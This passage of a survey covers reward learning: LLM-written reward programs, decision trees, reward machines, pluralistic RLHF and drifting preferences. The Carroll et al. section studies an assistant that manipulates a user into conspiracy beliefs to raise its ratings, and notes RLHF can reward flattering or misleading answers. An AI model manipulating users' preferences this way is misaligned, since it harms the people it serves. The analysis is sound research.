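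Each robot's reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model, enough for 20 new programs in each of 100 generations. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, evolve reward code with only 30 candidates per run, for $3 to $11 in model fees. At that price per program, 2,000 would cost roughly $200 to $730. But their method trains agents to score each candidate and needs a measure of task success, whereas GRACE can score a program on recorded states in moments.

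The last test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones. GRACE's programs separated expert from negative examples perfectly, but the negative examples came from other apps, so a program could do well just by checking which app was open. The researchers then trained an agent with these rewards in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator. Its average success over three tasks stayed at about 0.7, as it did with the true reward. Before training, the agent was already nearly perfect at the two stopwatch tasks, which is enough for an average of about 0.67, so it can hardly have learned the third task, setting the timer.

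### Weights, trees, machines and formulas

A weighted sum of features is the simplest readable reward, but it can't express "stay above an altitude of 50" unless one of the features encodes that threshold. A decision tree can express such rules because it divides situations by thresholds and gives each leaf a reward.

In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues fitted trees to 1,000 simulated preferences between pairs of flights. Their method estimates a total score for each flight, spreads it evenly over the flight's time steps, and gives each leaf the average score of the steps that fall in it. It adds whichever split corrects the largest number of wrongly predicted preferences, then prunes the tree. The final trees had about 20 leaves. The trees in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also use only one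 feature per split, like the simplified POETREE policies.

The trees' median losses on three tasks were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, on a scale where training on the true reward scores 0 and random flying scores 1. The neural networks' were 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. The trees did worst at formation flying, probably because the true reward there is a weighted sum, and a tree can only approximate a slope with steps.

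Rewards written as weights or trees can depend on past events only if the state records them. For example, if a mouse should eat and then drink, the water square should give a reward only after the mouse has visited the food. A reward machine tracks this order with a small diagram of stages, in which events move the agent from one stage to the next and the current stage determines the reward. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an office robot that receives no reward in its first stage but enters the second when it picks up the mail. Reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions.

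A temporal logic formula can state the mouse's task in one line, as "eventually food, and after that eventually water". A formula alone only separates runs that pass from runs that fail, so it can't express how long a detour the water is worth. One way to fit formulas is to score a list of candidates by how much more often demonstrators satisfy them than random behaviour would.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, fit reward machines from behaviour alone. If an agent arrives at the same square by two routes and then acts differently, the routes must have led to different stages. A logic solver finds every machine that satisfies all such constraints. (Their earlier method, in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), needed someone to label the squares first.)

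Shehab and colleagues tried this on a warehouse divided into 16 cells, where a robot goes back and forth between pick-up and drop-off points while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 machines were consistent with routes of up to three steps. With routes of up to nine steps, 12 remained, and these differed only in the names of their stages and labels. They also prove that routes longer than the number of cells times the square of the maximum number of stages add no further constraints. For 16 cells and four stages, the limit is 256 steps.

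This is a much stronger guarantee than GRACE offers, but it requires the exact probability of every action after every route. In a second 16-square task, the routes of up to nine steps produced 414 million constraints. Asking only about routes on which the remaining machines differed reduced this to 292,000, but an observer who has only old records can't ask for new routes.

| Form | What it can express | How researchers fit it |
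|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | Trade-offs between listed features | Gradients or least squares |
| Decision tree | Thresholds and combinations of features | Adding and pruning one split at a time |
| Reward machine | Stages, order and repetition | A logic solver, or demonstrations that fill gaps in a hand-written machine |
| Temporal-logic formula | Whether a whole run met a condition | Scoring candidate formulas |
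| Python program | All of the above | A language model proposes, and a fitness score selects |

The hand-written machines with gaps come from *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022).

### Does readable mean verifiable?

Sapora and colleagues describe their rewards as "inherently interpretable and verifiable". Their published programs support the first word better than the second.

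The BabyAI program gives a reward of 100 when the agent faces the target ball and otherwise $1/(1+d)$ per step, where $d$ is the distance to the ball. An agent beside the ball but facing away receives 0.5 per step. Success ends the episode, and with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, delaying it by one step reduces the discounted value of the final reward by only 0.1. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stand beside the ball until time has almost run out, then turn to face it. Anyone who can read code can find this flaw with a little arithmetic, which is an advantage over a reward represented by a neural network. But the flaw would not show up in the success rate, because an agent that delays still succeeds.

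The program for Hopper is harder to trust because its comments misdescribe part of the reward. According to the comments, the robot gets a "bonus" when the first number in its state is negative, because expert states usually have a negative value there. The code actually subtracts 2.5 for a value of −1 and 2 for a value of +1, so the negative value gets the larger penalty. The robot probably learned to hop anyway because the largest bonus is for the sixth number, which is forward speed in the standard simulator.

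Length is another obstacle. The program for setting a timer is about 220 lines long, and much of it is patterns for finding times in the text of a screen. One pattern reads minutes and seconds but ignores hours, so it would read "6 hours 5 minutes 0 seconds" as five minutes. GRACE's fitness formula doesn't penalize length, but it could. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) subtracts a penalty for long programs in a similar search. Reward machines have a further advantage, because an algorithm can always determine whether two of them give the same rewards, and no algorithm can do this for every pair of Python programs.

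Readers can check even a short, correct program only against a goal they already know. Bewley and colleagues found several errors in a tree with 17 leaves. The tree had learned the altitude threshold of 50 but missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and none of its rules used a distance below 43.3. The researchers could spot this because they had written the true reward themselves. With a real pilot, a preference for a distance of 43 might have looked reasonable.

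Demonstrations often fit many programs. If the food had stayed in the top-left corner in every run, including those of the random mouse, the two mouse programs would have exactly the same fitness, and the choice between "go to the corner" and "go to the food" would fall to the language model. It would probably choose the food, since people usually write programs about objects and not about corners. This prior is a large part of why eight demonstrations are enough, and it will usually be right. When it is wrong, a human reviewer is likely to share it and find the program convincing. (Reward machines have a milder version of this problem. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that several can encode the same reward and differ only on sequences that the environment never produces.)

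The same ambiguity caused some of GRACE's failures. In the two-door task, it often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. The researchers say that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to know the intended goal to supply one. A harder test would use demonstrators with unusual goals, such as an agent that goes to the corner whether or not there is food, to check whether the language model infers these goals rather than more typical ones.

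### One fixed reward

GRACE assumes that the reward stays the same throughout the record. Like the standard likelihood, its fitness score does not depend on the order of the record. If half the mice wanted food and half wanted water, a program that rewards either would distinguish all their final states from random ones but would not correctly describe any of the mice.

The multi-task version doesn't reveal a demonstrator's goal when nobody wrote it down, because it relies on an instruction that specifies the task. It does share code between tasks, which is useful to engineers. After about ten generations, the search wrote few new functions and mostly reused old ones, such as one that finds the agent's position. Combining GRACE with EM clustering could in principle infer unrecorded goals, but with three groups and ten rounds of EM, a full search for each refit would take about 60,000 model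 calls.

Code could also describe a goal that changes. A program for the liver transplant records might contain a line that starts using the MELD score in 2002, and an auditor could check that line more easily than a set of drifting weights. But if the search can write dates into the program, it could also fit any puzzling decision by adding an exception for that day.

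## Human feedback on language models: raters who differ and preferences that shift

Companies that train chatbots usually learn the reward from people's choices rather than writing it by hand. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as this is called, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the observed behaviour is a choice between two options. It usually assumes that all the choices reflect one fixed reward.

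### One score for every answer

The standard choice model dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $r(a)$ is the reward of answer $a$, a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This formula is the Boltzmann policy for two actions, and T-REX used it to learn from ranked demonstrations. As in T-REX, training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the chatbot on these rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

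The reward depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is judging or when. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the model represents every rater as slightly preferring it and sometimes choosing the other by mistake.

### Pooled choices and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The authors prove that if data is unlimited and every pair of answers appears equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

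Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, yet B gets the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model puts B's reward 0.31 above A's, and A's 1.24 above C's. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. B's lead comes entirely from beating C, which is nobody's first choice, and A would come first if C were left out of the data.

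Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people feel. If each rater values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, A's average value is 0.6, and B's is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the value that the majority puts on B. B is better on average if the majority values it at more than a third, but the comparisons don't show whether the majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such data, however many comparisons there are.

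Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer minority needs this information badly, but the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent falsely claim to like B least, the averages become 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A wins.

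The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports the objection that an election has a short list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast number of answers and changes as the data come in. A reward model also has to generalize from similar answers, because most pairs of answers never appear twice. The theorem shows what the training objective favours, but a trained network may deviate from it.

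### One comparison per person

In practice people are inconsistent as well as different. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user their own values between 0 and 1 and a Boltzmann choice rule with consistency $\alpha$. They then divide the best achievable average value by the average that a training method achieves, and look for the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, this ratio is at least

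$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\alpha}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}$$

for every method. At $\alpha = 5$, users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time, yet no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best average.

For large $\alpha$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice this bound. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the bound. It looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy beats more than half the time, so it would choose A in the example above. When the chatbot also has to stay close to the original model, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with $\alpha$, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. These are worst-case results, and the loss may be far smaller for an ordinary population.

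Repeated comparisons help because they show how strongly each person prefers one answer. Suppose 70 per cent of users value answer X 0.2 more than Y, and 30 per cent value Y 0.6 more than X. On average, users value Y 0.04 more than X. With $\alpha = 5$, the first group chooses X 73 per cent of the time and the second group 5 per cent, so X gets 53 per cent of all votes. If each user chose many times, the second group's more consistent choices would show that its preference is stronger.

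Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions are enough. When a user chooses one answer $W$ times out of $d$, one of their methods estimates the difference in value as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

and averages these estimates over users. In the example, the average favours Y only if each user makes at least eight comparisons. In general, the number required grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average value, and they prove that no method can do better. A more obvious method, which averages ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates, needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$.

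Their proof assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent. Someone who sees the same two answers eight times will probably remember the first choice and repeat it, which doesn't measure how strong the preference is. Existing data also contain too few choices per person. On LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses the time each choice takes as a sign of how strong the preference is.

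### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. Both can learn from existing anonymous comparisons.

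The test used a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the model was not given the criterion for each pair. The "harmful" column shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The cautious versions score an answer by the lowest 1 per cent of its distribution.

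| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

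The distribution alone made the results slightly worse, and the improvement came from using it cautiously. The test covers only the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of chatbots trained with those models. To check for hidden context, the researchers also measured the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. For the normal version, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

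The model can still miss a disagreement completely. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, and the normal version fits perfectly with equal means and any standard deviations, so it can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without information about the raters, no estimator of a broad standard type can reliably recover how much preferences vary.

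*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. In the example, one full ranking from each person would reveal the two groups. Three pairwise choices from each person would also reveal them, provided the record shows that the same person made all three.

### Learning a latent variable for each user

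Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make use of these links between choices. An encoder $q$ reads several comparisons $D_h$ from one user $h$ and produces a distribution over a latent variable $z$, a short list of numbers. The reward $r(a,z)$ then depends on the answer and on $z$. Training maximizes

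$$E_{z\sim q(z|D_h)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over users and their choices of $a$ over $b$, where $p(z)$ is a fixed prior and $\lambda$ a weight. It is the same kind of autoencoder that Hsiao and colleagues applied to robot demonstrations. Unlike clustering by reward, it doesn't require the analyst to set a number of groups. In the language tests, the model inferred a user's $z$ from between two and eight comparisons.

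The scale of the rewards was a problem here too, because they were much larger for some values of $z$ than for others. Poddar and colleagues replaced each option's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to the other options in the data, which is again the Borda count, but computed for one user at a time.

All the users in their language tests were simulated. In the larger dataset, GPT-4 had scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and each type of user always chose the answer that scored higher on one of these four qualities. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the tests with newer language models and got much worse results. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the user's choice.

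| Experiment | Reward model | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | Single score | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| | Distribution | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| | Latent variable | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| | Distribution | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| | Latent variable | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| | Latent variable with swapped choices | 63.7% | 62.2% |

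In the first experiment, the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two types of user, a single score is then very unlikely to exceed 50 per cent, so the latent variable's advantage looks larger than it would be on ordinary data. The single score reached 62.6 per cent in the second experiment, which suggests that Kim and Kim's data included many pairs on which the types agree.

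With four types of user, Kim and Kim found that the encoder gave the same output for everyone at every value of $\lambda$ they tried. They attribute this to noisy comparisons, which are hard to compress, and to a reward model that can do fairly well from the text alone. InfoGAIL's policies could ignore their codes in a similar way. (Training can also fail outright: in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), the encoder began to output invalid numbers on two simulated control tasks.)

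Their remedy pairs each user with an invented user who makes the opposite choices, and trains the encoder to give the two users opposite means and equal variances. This raised accuracy by about five points with four types of user but by only one point with two. In the two-type test, the original encoder already produced different outputs for different users, yet it predicted no better than a single score. A latent variable can therefore vary between users without carrying useful information about their preferences.

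### Do raters change their minds?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked real people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with 60 pairs per session and up to three days between sessions. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

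An inconsistency rate of 20 per cent need not mean that anyone's preferences changed. A Boltzmann chooser with a fixed reward who favours one patient 80 per cent of the time would be just as inconsistent. The measure pools repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it doesn't separate slips from slower change. Models fitted to each session give better evidence. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

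Personal reward models predicted some people's choices much less accurately than others'. The researchers split people at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. The personal models were wrong 16 percentage points more often for people in the lower half on both measures than for people in the upper half on both. A single language model trained on everyone's choices did worse than the personal models for every group, which supports modelling raters separately. However, the pooled model was also a different kind of model, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

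*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that some raters may have no preference about a pair of answers until someone asks, and may then make one up or choose arbitrarily. If so, a better model of preference drift would not help, because those raters' choices don't reflect a preference they already held.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

If preferences do change, the simplest response is to trust recent choices more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add this to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $r_\theta(x,a) = \tau \log\big(\pi_\theta(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\big)$ as the reward of answer $a$ to prompt $x$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original one, and $\tau$ a constant. An answer has a high reward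 if training has made it more probable. Non-stationary DPO minimizes

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,a_i) - r_\theta(x_i,b_i)\big),$$

where a rater preferred $a_i$ to $b_i$ at time $t_i$, and $T$ is the present. The factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and discounts the past, not the future as in an MDP. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13.5 time steps.

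The theory doesn't say how preferences move, only how far. If $\theta_t^*$ are the ideal parameters at time $t$, it assumes that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t\| \le B_T$$

for a known $B_T$. A sudden jump and a slow slide are both allowed if the total is small enough. For $d$ parameters, Son and colleagues then set $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. In one of their simulations, eight parameters move a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94. An analyst with real data would have to guess $B_T$.

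With $n$ comparisons, the bound on the lost reward is proportional to $d\,\sqrt{B_T}\; n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data if $B_T$ stays the same. The theory also assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so more data must come from a longer period. If preferences drift at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The guarantee is therefore useful only if drift slows or stops.

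The researchers created the drift in the test data themselves. One dataset moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The new method predicted the final opinions more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped. On a dataset whose labels switched abruptly from one reward model to another, the gap reached 20 points when the switch was recent and affected most pairs. With no drift, the two methods did equally well. In one set of tests, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the true date of the switch, which nobody would know in practice.

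*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) avoids weights by comparing only ratings that a person gave close together in time, assuming that the person's standards hardly change over a short period. So far the method has been applied to control tasks, not language models.

Discounting older answers is appropriate when preferences really change, but when answers vary only because of noise, it throws away older answers that are just as good as new ones. Discounting also tracks changes in who the raters are. If a company replaces some of its raters and the 40 per cent group in the first example becomes a majority, the training data will drift even though no one has changed their mind.

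### Preferences that the assistant can change

With the mice, the observer had no part in the drift. An assistant that talks to someone every day may cause it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $\Theta$ of possible states of the person's mind, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule becomes

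$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}\,|\,s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so the assistant's action can change what the person wants as well as the state of the world.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his usual state. The usual Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, and the believing Bob rates it at 100. If both rate inaction at 0, an assistant that always shows conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps by Bob's ratings at the time, while inaction earns 0. An assistant that maximizes the total of these ratings therefore turns him into a believer.

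The same numbers also fit a different case, in which Bob is afraid of water and the assistant can talk him into swimming lessons. He hates the first lesson, loves all the later ones, and becomes afraid again if they stop. Most people would want the assistant to step in here, although the mathematics is identical. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own example that changing the story can reverse a reader's judgement without changing the model.

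They compare eight objectives, and the two stories show a fault in each:

| Objective | Whose reward counts | Usual Bob and conspiracy theories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Shows them: 100 against 0 | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Shows them: 300 against 0 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Does nothing | Refuses the lessons, and keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
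| Natural shifts | Bob's at each step as it would have been without the assistant | Does nothing | Refuses the lessons, and shows conspiracy theories if he would have come to believe them anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the assistant may not alter how his preferences evolve | Does nothing | Refuses the lessons |
| Myopic | Bob's now, with no thought for later steps | Does nothing | Refuses the lessons, and keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
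| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which Bob is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob must do at least as well as under inaction | Does nothing | Refuses the lessons |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It considers only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction. From these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. It is the safest of the eight, but it often permits nothing except inaction. The researchers suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

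Ignoring changes in preference doesn't remove the incentive to cause them. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimizes for his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step has a reward of −10 under his new preferences.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It can prevent the system from influencing Bob, because doing so increases reward only from the third step. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans over a short period chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

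Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already pursue some of these objectives. Recommendation systems that count clicks resemble the real-time row. RLHF resembles the final row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that immediate feedback captures immediate approval and can miss what people think once they have acted on an answer. Waiting for that later judgement would catch advice that turns out badly, but it would not catch Bob's conversion, because Bob is satisfied once he believes.

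### Which changes should count?

The DR-MDP analysis assumes that the designer knows every $R_\theta$ and how the assistant's actions change $\theta$. In practice, the designer would have to infer both from behaviour that the assistant is influencing. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives stays hard even with perfect knowledge.

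Some proposals try to settle it by appealing to what a better-informed person would want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this for people who are finding out what they like, but not for genuine changes in values, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) extends the concern to groups. An assistant could satisfy people more easily if they all wanted the same thing, which gives it an incentive to make them more alike. In the A, B, C example, persuading the 40 per cent to like A would remove the conflict.

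The use of inaction as the baseline can also be challenged. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the DR-MDP but argues that influence is neither bad nor avoidable. Someone who relies on an assistant will be affected by its silence too, so doing nothing may not be neutral. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction can be hard to define and that most deployed systems will change people's preferences whatever their designers intend. The two papers disagree mainly about whether avoiding influence should be the default.

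Carroll and colleagues suggest one extension in which a reward function would rate changes in preference directly. The usual Bob could then object to becoming a believer and still welcome losing his fear of water, even though he dislikes the first step equally in both cases. Such a reward function would distinguish the two stories, but pairwise choices between answers don't provide the information it needs. Keswani and colleagues similarly conclude from the kidney data that researchers should also ask people for their reasons, because choices alone could not show why people had changed.

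## What behaviour cannot reveal: telling the assumptions apart

An agent chooses repeatedly between two options. It picks A 60 per cent of the time in the first month and 90 per cent in the second. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, which is called the logistic rule when there are two options, the log-odds of A depend on the agent's consistency $\alpha$ and on the gap between the two values:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha\,(Q_A - Q_B).$$

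The log-odds are 0.41 in the first month and 2.20 in the second. Four quite different stories produce exactly these numbers:

- The agent came to want A more. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap grew from 0.41 to 2.20.
- The agent became less erratic. The gap was 1 throughout, and $\alpha$ rose from 0.41 to 2.20.
- The agent learned. A was worth 2.20 more than B all along, but in the first month the agent put the difference at 0.41.
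- The record mixes two types of agent. One picks A 95 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the first type's share rose from 59 to 94 per cent.

A method that lets rewards drift would return the first explanation, a method that models a Bayesian learner would return the third, and a clustering method would return the fourth. None of their outputs would show that the other explanations fit equally well. A larger sample would make the figures of 60 and 90 more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the four explanations.

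This doesn't always matter. Someone choosing a present for the agent should pick A in every story, but a hospital auditor who asks whether doctors' priorities changed has to tell the first story from the second. The second and third stories overlap. Rawat and Rust describe an economic model in which the noise in people's choices reflects how hard it is to find out about the options. If information becomes easier to get, $\alpha$ rises because the agent knows more.

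### Seeing the same reward twice

Choices with later consequences bring back shaping, the ambiguity of one unknown number per state, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly. Suppose the agent follows a Boltzmann policy with soft $Q$ values, and the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. Assign any value $v(s)$ you like to each state. Exactly one reward then produces both the observed policy and those values:

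$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

We can check this by adding the discounted future value to both sides, which gives $Q(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\pi(a|s) + v(s)$. Because $v(s)$ is the same for every action, it cancels in the Boltzmann formula and leaves $\pi$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that there is essentially no other ambiguity under these assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and to rewards that vary from step to step, where the rewards of actions the agent never takes are also undetermined.

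A second agent can remove the ambiguity. Suppose eating a doughnut gives a reward of $x$ now and $y$ one step later, and going without gives nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds of eating it are $x + \gamma y$. A patient person with $\gamma = 0.9$ eats the doughnut 73 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are 1. This behaviour alone is consistent with a mild pleasure that has no consequences. An impatient person with $\gamma = 0.5$ eats it 95 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are 3. If both people have the same reward, then $x = 5.5$ and $y = -5$, which means the doughnut gives a large pleasure followed by a large regret.

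Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. The formula above must give the same reward for both agents, which yields one linear equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns per state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a condition that an analyst can check: with $|S|$ states, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if their matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. For three agents, the required rank is $3|S|-1$.

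On the nine-square grid there are 36 equations and 18 unknowns, and the rank must be 17. Two discount factors are enough, but only because the mouse can stay put by pushing against a wall. If every move took it to a neighbouring square, and the squares were coloured like a chessboard, it would alternate between light and dark. A bonus for dark squares would then never affect its choices, since it would land on one every other step whatever it did.

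The theorem assumes exact knowledge of both policies. If the two discount factors in the doughnut example had been 0.9 and 0.85, an error of 0.1 in one person's log-odds would have changed the estimated regret by 2. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank condition is also fragile, because small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank of a matrix. Restricting the reward to a few known features makes identification easier.

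The problematic assumption is that the two agents share a reward. The impatient person might like doughnuts more, and two numbers are not enough to rule that out. On the grid, the assumptions can be partly tested, because the two policies have 54 free numbers between them and the reward has 35, apart from the constant, so a false assumption would have to pass 19 checks. A failed check would not show which assumption was false. An analyst who treats one agent in two different months as the two agents has to assume that its reward did not change in between, which is the point in question. Alternating the two environments within each month would be better, because the reward would have little time to change between them.

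An observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that recovers a reward over $d$ states to accuracy $\epsilon$ from a number of environments that grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. But some ambiguity remains no matter how many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays undetermined if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else. For example, a dam operator's water releases cannot bring or prevent rain, so an observer cannot learn from them how much the operator dislikes rain. For the same reason, the observer can predict the releases without knowing this.

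### A reward for every moment

If the reward may change freely with time, the formula of Cao and colleagues applies at each step:

$$R_t(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\pi_t(a|s) + v_t(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s').$$

Setting every $v_t$ to zero leaves $R_t = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\pi_t$, which gives an action a higher reward the more likely the agent is to take it. This reward reproduces the behaviour of a thirsty mouse or a transplant surgeon, but also that of a pair of dice, which have no wants. A perfect fit from a freely varying reward is therefore no evidence that the agent has wants or that they changed.

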